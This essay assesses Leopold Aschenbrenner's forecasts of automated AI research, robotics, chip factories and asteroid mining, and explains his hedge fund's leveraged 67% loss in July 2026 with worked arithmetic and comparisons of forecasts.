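Besides the 19 agent hours for each human hour at Anthropic, Aschenbrenner reports that the lab's engineers produced 45 times as much code as in 2024. He also reports that OpenAI's agents worked about 8 days for each human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. The two labs' figures are hard to compare because the length of an agent-day is unclear. If it is 24 hours and a human working day is 8, OpenAI's agents worked 24 hours per human hour, more than Anthropic's 19. If both days are 8 hours, OpenAI's agents worked 8 hours per human hour, fewer than Anthropic's.

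Agent hours are a poor measure of progress because they include time spent on ideas that fail. At Anthropic, they rose 95-fold between February and the end of August, but METR could still describe the whole period since October 2025 with a single rate of improvement.

Lines of code have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company's output in the second quarter of 2026 as eight times the earlier level per engineer, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing for himself, tried to work out the true gain from that figure. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on code, and they now produce *M* times as much of it, a standard economic model gives the gain in each researcher's output, *U*, as:

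*U* = *M*<sup>*β*</sup>

If researchers spent half their time on code, producing eight times as much of it makes them about 2.8 times as productive. But research also needs computing power. Kwa uses Greenblatt's rough estimate that people's work counts for 55% and computing for 45%, and finds that research as a whole goes 1.77 times as fast.

The model assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In one METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for comparable tasks. Kwa also describes code that people at METR would never have written by hand, such as a program to chart every task in a project, or a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one quick check. After allowing for this, Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher, but notes that others at METR disagree.

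Aschenbrenner's figure of 45 gives a much less certain answer. The same formula makes each researcher 6.7 times as productive, but this depends on how well extra code can replace other work, such as thinking about results. Kwa shows that this hardly matters for an eightfold increase, where a wide range of assumptions gives answers between 2.75 and 2.91. For a 45-fold increase, the same assumptions give anything from 3.7 to 12. Research as a whole would then go two to four times as fast if computing grew at its usual rate. This is consistent with METR's estimate but adds little to it.

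People's own estimates of the speedup are not much more reliable. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In its early 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about as much. METR (2026) later found signs of a real gain. Tasks took 18% less time for programmers who returned from the first experiment and 4% less for new ones, but both confidence intervals included no change. The true gain could be much larger, because the tasks and programmers that benefited most from AI tended to drop out.

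Speed on a task can also differ from useful output, as METR (2026) points out in a survey with separate questions about the two. A researcher who makes a chart in five minutes instead of an hour has worked 12 times as fast, but gains nothing if nobody needed the chart.

### What AI can't hurry

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on programming and analysis and 20 on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times faster, that part takes 8 days, but the waiting still takes 20. The project then takes 28 days, which is only about 3.6 times faster.

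In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

| Programming and analysis | Waiting for training runs | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | No change, 20 days | 28 days | 3.6-fold |
| 100 times faster | No change, 20 days | 20.8 days | 4.8-fold |
| Instant | No change, 20 days | 20 days | 5-fold |
| 10 times faster | 40% less, 12 days | 20 days | 5-fold |

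Cutting the waiting by 40% saves as much time here as making all the programming instant. A lab can shorten the wait by giving each project more chips, or by running fewer and better experiments. A researcher can also start a second project while the first one runs, which raises total output, but the second project needs chips too.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster people must be working. If overall progress has doubled because of better algorithms, algorithms must be advancing two to three times as fast. She assumes that people's work and experimental computing matter equally, so without extra computing, people's work must increase by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By the same rule, the fivefold pace in Aschenbrenner's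 median would require people and AI together to do 25 times as much research work, before any allowance for harder ideas.

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to the results of the staff polls. The agreement is encouraging, but the polls are a very rough measure and her equal weights are a simplification. With Greenblatt's weights, tripling algorithmic progress takes about 7.4 times as much work, rather than nine times.

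METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, according to Lorica. This is probably the most important finding for Aschenbrenner, because his forecast depends on the acceleration continuing. It is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

### Can AI choose better experiments?

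If chips are scarce, the best way to speed up research is to learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can do this, using eight open-ended problems similar to those the frontier labs work on. The model under test designs an experiment, a coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model gets the same coding agent, so being a better programmer doesn't help. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

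Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. The confidence interval for the 2.3 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at the low end Claude was more efficient than the experts. Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

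This helps Aschenbrenner's case, because he accepts that researchers may be able to run only about twice as many experiments. If they learned 2.3 times as much from each one, algorithms could advance 4.6 times as fast, close to the fivefold pace he needs. But today's pace must already include some of that gain, because Anthropic's researchers use such models. The problems are also small. At November's rent, 40 hours on an H100 costs about $124, while a wrong decision about a frontier training run can waste many millions of dollars.

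The final scores have not accelerated in the same way, and have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be true because progress on a problem usually slows towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score of 50. A model that finishes at 55 may have passed 50 after 17 hours, which makes it 2.3 times as efficient even though its final score is just 10% higher. Efficiency matters more for routine improvements that labs already know how to look for, while the final score matters more if superintelligence needs ideas that people would never have found.

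*TasteVal* also gives the model its problem, while researchers have to choose their own. AI seems weaker at choosing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to the researchers' but did much worse at matching their concrete approaches. A proposal can be good even if nobody published it, so this test partly measures how well AI predicts what researchers will do.

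Anthropic tested judgment more directly, with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had ranked. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the rankings 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Lambert's doubt about whether AI will have good ideas of its own therefore still has some support, although it looks weaker for designing experiments than for choosing what to study.

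### Other forecasters' dates

METR's study has already changed some well-known forecasts. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Two of the group's members, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

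The group's forecasts use two milestones. The first is an automated coder, at which point a lab would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, at which point a lab would rather have AI do its research alone than have the world's best human researchers do it without AI. Aschenbrenner expects something close to the second milestone at the end of 2027.

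In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the three had a new method, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes. They estimate how much AI speeds up the labs' programmers and assume that the gain above normal speed keeps doubling. A programmer who is now twice as fast as normal would become three times as fast, then five, then nine. As of August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the three, gave a superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

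Five days after METR published its study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of their 2025 scenario.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's simple model | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
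| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Almost full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner | November 2026 | Claude does 95% of Anthropic's research and development | November 2027 |

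METR's *Notes* contains the forecast for 2032, and Mowshowitz quotes Todd's. Aschenbrenner's timetable is therefore no longer unusual among professional AI forecasters. But the forecasts from November are not independent. Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate, Todd extends Anthropic's internal data, and Aschenbrenner uses figures from both METR and the labs. If METR's estimate turned out to be 1.3 instead of 2, most of these dates would move later. Kokotajlo's date moved by at least a year in less than three months, largely because of a study whose main evidence outsiders can't read.

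### What 2027 could show

Anthropic's index is the simplest test. If its points keep rising in line with ordinary years of progress, the 2027 forecasts translate as follows.

| Pace in 2027 | Ordinary years of progress | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the old pace | 1 | 15 points |
| Same as since October 2025 | 1.9 | 29 points |
| Low end of Aschenbrenner's range | 2 | 30 points |
| His median | 3 | 45 points |
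| High end of his range | 6 | 90 points |

A rise of 45 points would confirm his central forecast. A rise of about 29 would mean that AI still speeds up research but the effect has stopped growing, which would be strong evidence against superintelligence in 2028. A rise near 15 would suggest that METR mistook a good year for a lasting change.

The answer will not be clear by the summer. If progress speeds up evenly during the year, Aschenbrenner's median implies about 19 points by the end of June, compared with 14 or 15 at the present pace. That difference is less than two months of progress, so one strong model released a little early could account for it. The tests may be another problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

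His forecast of 50% automation by June is more useful as an early check, provided somebody outside Anthropic measures it. A fair test would measure the share of the work, weighted by how long it used to take, that now goes from idea to usable result without a person. If METR repeats its study in mid-2027 and still finds that AI mainly assists people, 95% by November will be very unlikely. If agents run whole research projects by then and their improvements end up in the next Claude, the timetable will look much more plausible. Another rise in agent hours would be little evidence either way, even if it matched his projection of 49.

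Tests of research judgment could give a warning sooner. If efficiency on *TasteVal* kept doubling every three months, it would reach about 37 times the human level by October 2027. A much lower score could still support his forecast, but one that stayed near 2.3 would mean that AI had stopped getting better at using scarce chips. Scores on Anthropic's test of research proposals should rise as well. A model that is about to replace human researchers ought to agree with them at least as often as they agree with each other, and the model tested is currently 17 percentage points short of that.

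## How soon could robots build factories and mine asteroids?

Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2027 are mostly about software, but from 2028 they increasingly depend on machines. Landymore quotes his remark that "2027 might be the last year that feels vaguely normal". He forecasts a possible "ChatGPT moment" for robotics late in 2027, AI-designed chips and robot-built factories from 2028, and gold mined from asteroids in the early 2030s.

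### The cost of putting robots to work

Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks Aschenbrenner underestimates how expensive and difficult it would be to introduce robots quickly. Internetua reports this objection from *Business Insider*'s round-up of reactions but doesn't detail his reasoning.

The robot's price is probably the smaller part of the problem. Suppose a humanoid costs $20,000, or $60,000 with grippers, safety equipment and setup, and replaces a worker who costs $25 an hour, or $50,000 a year. If the robot works half as fast as a person but for two shifts a day, it does the same amount of work and pays for itself in about 14 months, before repairs and supervision. At a fifth of a person's speed it takes three years, and by then a much better model will be on sale. Golub's objection is therefore strong while robots are slow and need a lot of help, but it would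 weaken quickly if they improved as much as Aschenbrenner expects.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also doubt that the economy will change quickly, although they are "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its abilities has already begun. They expect long delays before those abilities affect the economy. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Aschenbrenner said in his 2024 essay that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. An economy doubles in about two years and eight months at 30%, and in 14 years at 5%. Robots that could build more robots would shorten the delays, so this disagreement depends heavily on how soon robots can do useful work without people.

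### What robots can do now

Robots still do poorly on unfamiliar tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists a score of 20.5% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark for π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. A version that Multiverse Computing shrank by 60% scored 30.8% and runs on a small computer that a robot can carry. Progress like this costs little and can spread fast, but 30.8% is far below what a robot needs to work unsupervised.

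A success rate also leaves out speed, cost and the help a robot needs after a mistake. Suppose a robot in a car factory picks one part every 30 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. It handles 960 parts in an eight-hour shift and fails 48 times. If a person needs two minutes to fix each failure, one person could look after five robots. That might be worthwhile in a car factory, where parts come in known shapes, the floor is flat and the light is good. A building site changes every day, and mistakes there, such as dropping a steel beam, can do more damage.

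The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that AI-powered robots still struggle with simple jobs such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. OpenAI took three years and nine months to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. If robots are at the GPT-2 stage at the end of 2026 and improve at the same pace, they will reach the ChatGPT stage in the autumn of 2030. At three times that pace, they will get there in about March 2028, a few months after Aschenbrenner's date. The comparison is rough, but it shows that his robot forecast depends on the same acceleration as the rest of the letter.

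Language models could learn from the enormous amount of text already on the internet, but robots had no similar record of such things as how a hand feels its way around a tangled cable. In November 2025 the company Generalist announced that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of real handling data. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 7.3 million hours in a year, 27 times as much. The data shortage could therefore ease quickly once companies have enough robots in use, but companies have little reason to buy robots that don't yet work well.

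### From thousands of robots to millions

ChatGPT spread within weeks because its users already owned phones and computers. A breakthrough in robot software would have far fewer machines to run on. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them Chinese. Factories also had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and better software could make many of these more useful. But most are arms bolted to the floor, so they cannot move around a building site.

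Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree launched its small R1 in July 2025 at $5,900, and the American-Norwegian company 1X offered its household robot NEO for $20,000 that October. But the R1, at about 25 kilograms, is too light for heavy work, and 1X planned to have staff guide NEO remotely through chores it had not learned.

The next table starts from Omdia's figure of 13,000 robots and shows what would happen if output doubled every year or every six months and no robots wore out.

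| Year | Built that year (doubling every year) | Total since 2025 | Built that year (doubling every six months) | Total since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 39,000 | 52,000 | 65,000 |
| 2028 | 104,000 | 195,000 | 832,000 | 1.1 million |
| 2030 | 416,000 | 819,000 | 13.3 million | 17.7 million |
| 2032 | 1.7 million | 3.3 million | 213 million | 284 million |

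Tesla is a good precedent for doubling every year. It delivered about 2,650 Model S cars in 2012 and 1.31 million cars of all models in 2022, so its output doubled roughly every 13 months for a decade. At about that pace, the world would have 3.3 million humanoids at the end of 2032, fewer than half the number of construction workers in the United States today. Doubling every six months would require robot makers to build more than twice as many robots in 2032 as the car industry now builds cars. That seems possible only if robots do most of the work in the factories of robot makers and their suppliers.

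A few important projects would need far fewer robots. TSMC had more than 10,000 builders at its Arizona chip factories, so even in the slower case there would be enough robots for about 19 such sites by the end of 2028, if each could do a person's work. In the early years, the robots' limited skill is a bigger obstacle than their number.

Companies also take time to trust a new machine. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the security company Asylon will test Agility's Digit humanoid in aircraft inspections at an American air base, under an 18-month contract. If the work starts soon, the test will end around the middle of 2028, by which time Aschenbrenner expects robots to have begun building data centres. The current market is also small. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites *The Wall Street Journal*'s figure that about $10 billion of Nvidia's annual revenue, or about 3%, comes from robots, cars and drones.

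### How long factories and power take

TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about two years and eight months, from April 2022 to December 2024, with crews working around the clock. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. The US average had risen to 918 days by the 2010s, which suggests that rules and local experience matter as well as technology.

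| Step | Recent time | What better AI or robots could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | About 2 to 3.5 years | Design, construction, finding faults in new machines | Permits, waiting for specialised machines |
| Making an advanced chip | 14 to 20 weeks | Queues between machines | Hundreds of processing steps in sequence |
| Large transformer | About 2.5 years from order | Factory expansion, winding and assembly | Supply of special steel, testing |
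| Large gas turbine | Up to 7 years from order | Factory expansion, casting methods | Testing, orders already ahead in the queue |
| Grid connection for an American power plant | Nearly 5 years | Engineering studies | Permits, new lines, disputes over who pays |

The chip-making times come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the transformer figure from Wood Mackenzie, the turbine figure from S&P Global and the connection time from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Most of the wait for power equipment, including the seven years for a turbine, is queueing rather than manufacturing. Manufacturers have more orders than their factories can handle, and after past slumps they are wary of building new factories. A persuasive forecast of demand, or a customer willing to pay for a new factory, could shorten the queue even without smarter machines.

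Some of these delays are also avoidable. In 2024 Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines. Bloom Energy, one of the fund's largest positions, promised in 2025 to supply fuel cells for a whole Oracle data centre within 90 days. Robots could therefore speed up data centre construction fairly soon, if chips and generating equipment are available.

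Chip factories are harder. Suppose one takes 36 months, with six for design and permits, 18 for the building, and 12 for installing the machines and getting them to make good chips. If AI halves the first stage, robots working day and night halve the second, and better diagnosis of faults cuts the third to eight months, the total falls to 20 months. A company that started planning a factory in January 2028 would then get its first chips in September 2029 instead of January 2031.

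Those chips could help design a better factory, but the next one would open in May 2031 and the one after that in January 2033. This pace seriously limits Aschenbrenner's physical phase. AI can try new algorithms many times a year, while chip factories would go through only three generations in five years, even with these large savings. Companies can build many factories at once, but they all need machines from the same few suppliers. In 2024, for example, ASML sold only 44 of its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

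AI could plausibly design important parts of chips by 2028, since engineers already use it for some of this work. Robots could do simple, repetitive jobs in data centres by 2029. They probably won't do most of the work of building a chip factory before the early 2030s, unless the breakthrough predicted for 2027 arrives on time and works outdoors almost immediately.

### 127 grams

Three space missions have brought material back from asteroids, about 127 grams in total. Japan's Hayabusa returned in 2010, after seven years, with less than a thousandth of a gram. Hayabusa2 took six years to bring back 5.4 grams and cost about 29 billion yen (roughly $260 million). NASA's OSIRIS-REx left in 2016 and returned in 2023 with 121.6 grams from the asteroid Bennu. It cost about $1.16 billion, or $9.5 million a gram, compared with about $129 a gram for gold at $4,000 an ounce.

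OSIRIS-REx was a scientific mission, and a mining company would spread the cost of a spacecraft over a much larger cargo. But the rock would still contain very little gold. Meteorites similar to Bennu contain about 0.15 grams of gold per tonne. Bennu has a mass of about 73 million tonnes, so the whole asteroid probably holds only about 11 tonnes of gold. All of it would be worth $1.4 billion, little more than NASA spent to bring back 121.6 grams of dust.

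Metallic asteroids are richer in gold. Iron meteorites often contain around one gram per tonne. The best-known target is Psyche, which is over 200 kilometres wide and seems to contain a lot of metal. It could hold far more gold than people have ever mined. But NASA's Psyche spacecraft, launched in October 2023, will not arrive until August 2029. It will then study the asteroid from orbit for about two years, without landing. Scientists will still be finding out what Psyche is made of at the time Aschenbrenner suggests for asteroid mining.

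Private asteroid-mining companies have not got far. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries both set out to mine asteroids, but new owners bought them in 2018 and 2019 before either had reached one. AstroForge, a Californian company founded in 2022, launched a small satellite in April 2023 to test refining in orbit but could not get the experiment to work. In February 2025 it launched the Odin spacecraft to photograph a near-Earth asteroid, but lost contact soon afterwards. AstroForge is mainly interested in platinum-group metals, which are much more abundant than gold in metallic asteroids, so it is a poor example of a coming gold rush.

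### Could it happen by the early 2030s?

The shortest useful trips go to asteroids whose orbits are close to Earth's. China launched Tianwen-2 to one of these in May 2025 and expects its sample back in late 2027, a round trip of about two and a half years. Preparation takes time too, and NASA launched OSIRIS-REx five years after deciding to fund it. Superhuman engineers could prepare a mission much faster. If they began in January 2028 and were ready to launch in 18 months, a spacecraft with Tianwen-2's travel time could be back at the end of 2031.

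So a small shipment in the early 2030s is conceivable, but a large one is much harder. To bring home ten tonnes of gold from rock with one gram per tonne, a spacecraft would have to process ten million tonnes of rock. Over a year, that would be about 27,000 tonnes a day, the output of a large mine on Earth. It would have to do this in almost no gravity, where drills push themselves away from the surface and loose rock drifts off. The cargo would be worth about $1.3 billion and equal one day's output from the world's gold mines.

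The robots would also have to work without human guidance. When OSIRIS-REx took its sample, a radio signal from Earth needed about 18 minutes to reach it, so nobody could guide its arm in real time. A robot that succeeded at 95% of its movements would fail about 50,000 times in a million, and it would have to recover from each failure without help.

Machines that copied themselves could speed up asteroid mining. NASA's 1980 study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* described a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would build a copy of itself from local material in a year. Lowering the price of gold by 90% would require processing about two trillion tonnes of rock from a metallic asteroid. Suppose one such factory reached the asteroid at the start of 2032, and that it and each copy could also process a million tonnes of rock a year, a generous assumption for their size. If the number of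 factories doubled every year, the work would take 21 years, until 2053. If the number doubled every six months, the work would take 11 years, until the end of 2042.

Superintelligence might find much faster methods, but spacecraft would still need time to travel, and the first machines would have to survive conditions that nobody has been able to test fully on Earth. Even if superintelligence arrives in 2028, asteroid mining seems very unlikely to flood the gold market before 2040, though nervous investors could sell their gold long before then.

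## What a wrong date costs an investor

Several of Aschenbrenner's dates look too early, especially those for robots and asteroid mining. Musk's point about timing was that an early forecast can cost an investor as much as a false one. The fund has already faced this risk once, when it lost 67% of its value in July 2026 even though AI kept improving.

### How the fund lost 67% in July

According to 晓静, before the crash the fund owned about $160 of shares and held about $100 of short positions for every $100 of investors' money.

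Aschenbrenner bet against the American memory maker Micron to protect the fund's holdings in SK Hynix and Kioxia. If memory prices dropped, all three stocks should fall, and the gain from betting against Micron would cover part of the loss on the other two. He also bet against software and IT outsourcing companies, which he expected AI to hurt.

Neither bet worked in July. Micron fell much less than SK Hynix and Kioxia, so the insurance paid too little. 张雅琦 (2026), in *爆仓前最后一个月，“AI股神”加仓美光、闪迪*, reports that Micron fell 29% and SanDisk, another of the fund's memory holdings, fell 47%. An investor with $100 in SanDisk and a $100 short position in Micron would have lost $47 on SanDisk and gained $29 on Micron, a net loss of $18. The software and outsourcing companies rose 30% to 50%.

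A simplified example reproduces the loss. Suppose the shares the fund owned fell 30% and the shares it had shorted rose 19% on average:

Loss on owned shares: $160 × 30% = $48

Loss on short positions: $100 × 19% = $19

Total loss on $100 of capital: $67

The 19% is a plausible assumption. The fund would have seen about that figure if 70% of its short positions were in companies that rose 40% and the rest were in Micron.

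The fund would have lost $48 with no short positions, but only $18 if all the shorted shares had fallen 30% too. AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) explains that the bets on AI suppliers and against software "pointed the same way". When investors became less excited about AI, they sold chip shares and bought back shares in the software companies they had feared AI would ruin, so the fund lost on both bets.

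### Why it had to sell

Lenders want a fund's own capital to stay large compared with its positions, because that capital absorbs losses before the lenders do. In the example, the fund becomes much riskier to lend to even though it buys nothing.

| Stage | Shares owned | Short positions | Capital left | Positions per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | $160 | $100 | $100 | $2.60 |
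| Halfway through the fall | $136 | $109.50 | $66.50 | $3.70 |
| End of the fall | $112 | $119 | $33 | $7.00 |

To restore its original proportions at the end, the fund would have to sell $59 of shares and buy back $86 of the shares it has shorted. Selling lowers the price of the shares it still owns, and buying back raises the price of those it is still betting against, so both add to its losses. Other traders can profit by making the same trades first. 晓静 reports that selling grew heavier after word of the fund's cash shortage spread.

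Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan asked for collateral that Aschenbrenner could not provide, according to AI World. At the end of July he sold most of the fund's public shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's much larger hedge fund company. 虎嗅网 reports that he sold about $16 billion of shares within 36 hours. That is far less than 1.6 times the fund's June capital, so the fund had presumably sold many of its shares already. It kept its stake in Anthropic, which was still private.

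Citadel paid roughly 10% below market prices, 张雅琦 reports, which would have cost the fund $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion. About a day later the same shares rose 15% to 29%, according to 虎嗅网. The fund missed a gain of $2.4 billion to $4.6 billion on $16 billion of shares, or roughly a sixth to a third of the capital it had left. An investor without lenders could have waited for the rebound. But the sale may look better in hindsight, because memory shares halved again between early October and late November.

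In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed four banks about the timing of trades. 虎嗅网, citing *The New York Times* and Reuters, adds that the inquiry was at an early stage and that no one had been accused of wrongdoing.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the leverage as roughly four to one. The fund can't have held shares worth four times its capital all month, because a 30% fall would then have wiped it out. But in the example, its positions come to exceed four times its capital during the fall, so both figures could describe the same portfolio at different times.

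The Micron bet is harder to explain. 张雅琦 reports that the fund's filing for 30 June shows about $11 billion in Micron and SanDisk, after large purchases of both in the second quarter. Such filings leave out short sales, so the fund may have had a separate bet against Micron, or it may have changed its mind in July. The filing also shows that the fund had cut its put options on Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, which left it with less protection against a fall.

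Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, concluded in August that the problem was how conviction had affected the fund's management of its positions, not the AI bet itself, according to 虎嗅网. This seems mostly right, since a fund without borrowed money would have survived the same month easily. But the bet against software companies would have lost money even without borrowing. Aschenbrenner may be right that AI will eventually ruin these companies, but their shares rose by up to half while he waited.

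### Who lost and who is still ahead

The fund lost 67% in July and 65% over the third quarter, which implies that it gained about 6% over August and September combined. At the end of September, it was still up 88.5% for the year.

How much an investor has left depends almost entirely on when they joined. The next table combines these figures with the 2025 quarterly returns Varun gives.

| Date of investment | Value of $100 at the end of September 2026 |
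|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | $653 |
| End of June 2025 | $391 |
| End of September 2025 | $294 |
| End of December 2025 | $189 |
| End of June 2026 | $35 |

Anyone who joined after the fund was already up 88.5% for 2026 had lost money by September. There may have been many such people. The roughly $4 billion in the fund at the start of the year would have grown to about $22 billion by the end of June, but the fund held nearly $40 billion by then, so up to $18 billion may have belonged to people who invested during the year.

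Someone who joined at the end of June needs a gain of 186% to recover, since $35 must grow to $100. At 20% a year that takes nearly six years, and at 50% a year about two years and seven months.

Varun puts the July loss at about $35 billion. That looks too high, because 67% of a fund worth $40 billion to $45 billion is $27 billion to $30 billion.

### The new rules

Aschenbrenner accepts much of the blame. In the letter he describes "an arrogant West Coast attitude" towards investors in New York, and writes that "the market humbled us". 周艾琳 (2026) reports in *暴亏七位数仍在“抄底”* that he admitted the fund was not used to taking profits. Some shares he expected to rise tenfold had tripled by June, and the fund kept them because it thought they could triple again.

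Keeping a stock that has risen makes a portfolio less diverse. If a stock that makes up a fifth of a portfolio triples while the rest stays flat, it becomes 43% of the total, even though the investor never decided to buy more of it.

Dina reports that besides ending its borrowing and suspending short selling, the fund is hiring an experienced chief risk officer, has a new chief compliance officer, and is not taking new money from investors for now. Aschenbrenner may borrow again one day, though less than before.

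Under these rules, the July fall in the example would have cost the fund $30 of every $100 instead of $67. The fund would have needed a 43% gain to recover instead of 203%, and no lender could have forced it to sell. This is a real change, but Aschenbrenner has left himself free to undo it.

### Can a fund without debt still suffer a lasting loss?

The letter opens with a promise: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." Without debt, the fund can't owe more than it has, but it could still lose most of its investors' money.

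The table compares three ways of investing $100 in a share that Aschenbrenner expects to rise fivefold by the end of 2028. The second investor borrows another $100 and must sell if the share price halves. The third buys call options that expire at the end of 2028. In the third row, the share is still at half its starting price when the options expire.

| What happens to the share | Own money only | With $100 borrowed | Call options |
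|---|---|---|---|
| Rises fivefold by the end of 2028 | $500 | $900, before interest | Very large gain |
| Halves, then reaches the same price by the end of 2028 | $500 | $0 | Very large gain |
| Halves, then reaches the same price by the end of 2030 | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Halves and never recovers | $50 | $0 | $0 |

A two-year delay mainly lowers the yearly return for an investor with no debt. A fivefold gain is 124% a year over two years and 50% a year over four, which is still excellent. An option holder facing the same delay loses everything. Call options on Bloom Energy and Nebius made up nearly half of the fund's September filing, measured by the value of the shares they covered.

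The companies may have debts too. Suppose a neocloud owns $10 billion of data centres and has borrowed $8 billion to build them. If rents drop and the data centres fall in value to $8 billion, almost nothing remains for shareholders. A later boom in computing helps them only if the company survives until then without issuing many new shares.

Investors can also need their money when prices are low. 周艾琳 describes Terry, an engineer at one of the largest American technology companies, who put most of his savings into AI shares. By late November those shares were nearly 50% below their peak. His employer's shares, which make up almost half of his pay, were down nearly 25%, and the company was laying people off. He had paper losses of more than $1 million and might have to sell if he lost his job. A fund can also have to sell if its investors ask for their money back.

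The autumn sell-off that hurt Terry came after the period covered by the fund's reported returns. Nvidia lost about $2.7 trillion of market value in just over a month, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, fell 20% from its peak. On 20 November alone, the main index of American chip shares dropped more than 10%. A 47% fall in the fund's value since September would have erased its gain for the year. The fund probably did better than a portfolio of memory shares, because its large stake in Anthropic gained from the company's share sale.

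### A shutdown or a slowdown

Aschenbrenner sees about a 10% chance that an accident leads governments to halt AI and that share prices then fall about 80%. Prices would have to rise fivefold to recover from that, or nearly sevenfold if they fell 85%.

These odds can be used to work out how much he should have borrowed. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a formula in 1956 for the size of bet that makes an investor's money grow fastest over many repeated bets:

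*f* = *p* / *a* − *q* / *b*

Here *f* is the amount to invest as a multiple of capital, *p* is the chance of winning, *b* is the gain per dollar, *q* is the chance of losing and *a* is the loss per dollar. If AI shares have a 90% chance of tripling and a 10% chance of falling 80%, then *f* is 0.9 / 0.8 − 0.1 / 2, or about 1.08. If they could rise tenfold instead of tripling, *f* is only 1.11. It never exceeds 1.125, however large the possible gain. If the possible fall is 85% instead of 80%, the limit is about 1.06.

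The fund owned shares worth 1.6 times its capital, so an 80% fall would have cost it $128 for every $100 of capital. Its short positions might have made this worse, because software shares would probably rise if governments banned the technology that threatened those companies. The formula leaves out interest and assumes that all the shares move together, but both simplifications are fairly close to the fund's situation. So Aschenbrenner was borrowing far too much before July by his own estimate of the danger, even if he was right about everything else.

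A deliberate slowdown is less dramatic and perhaps more likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the company the fund favours most, proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

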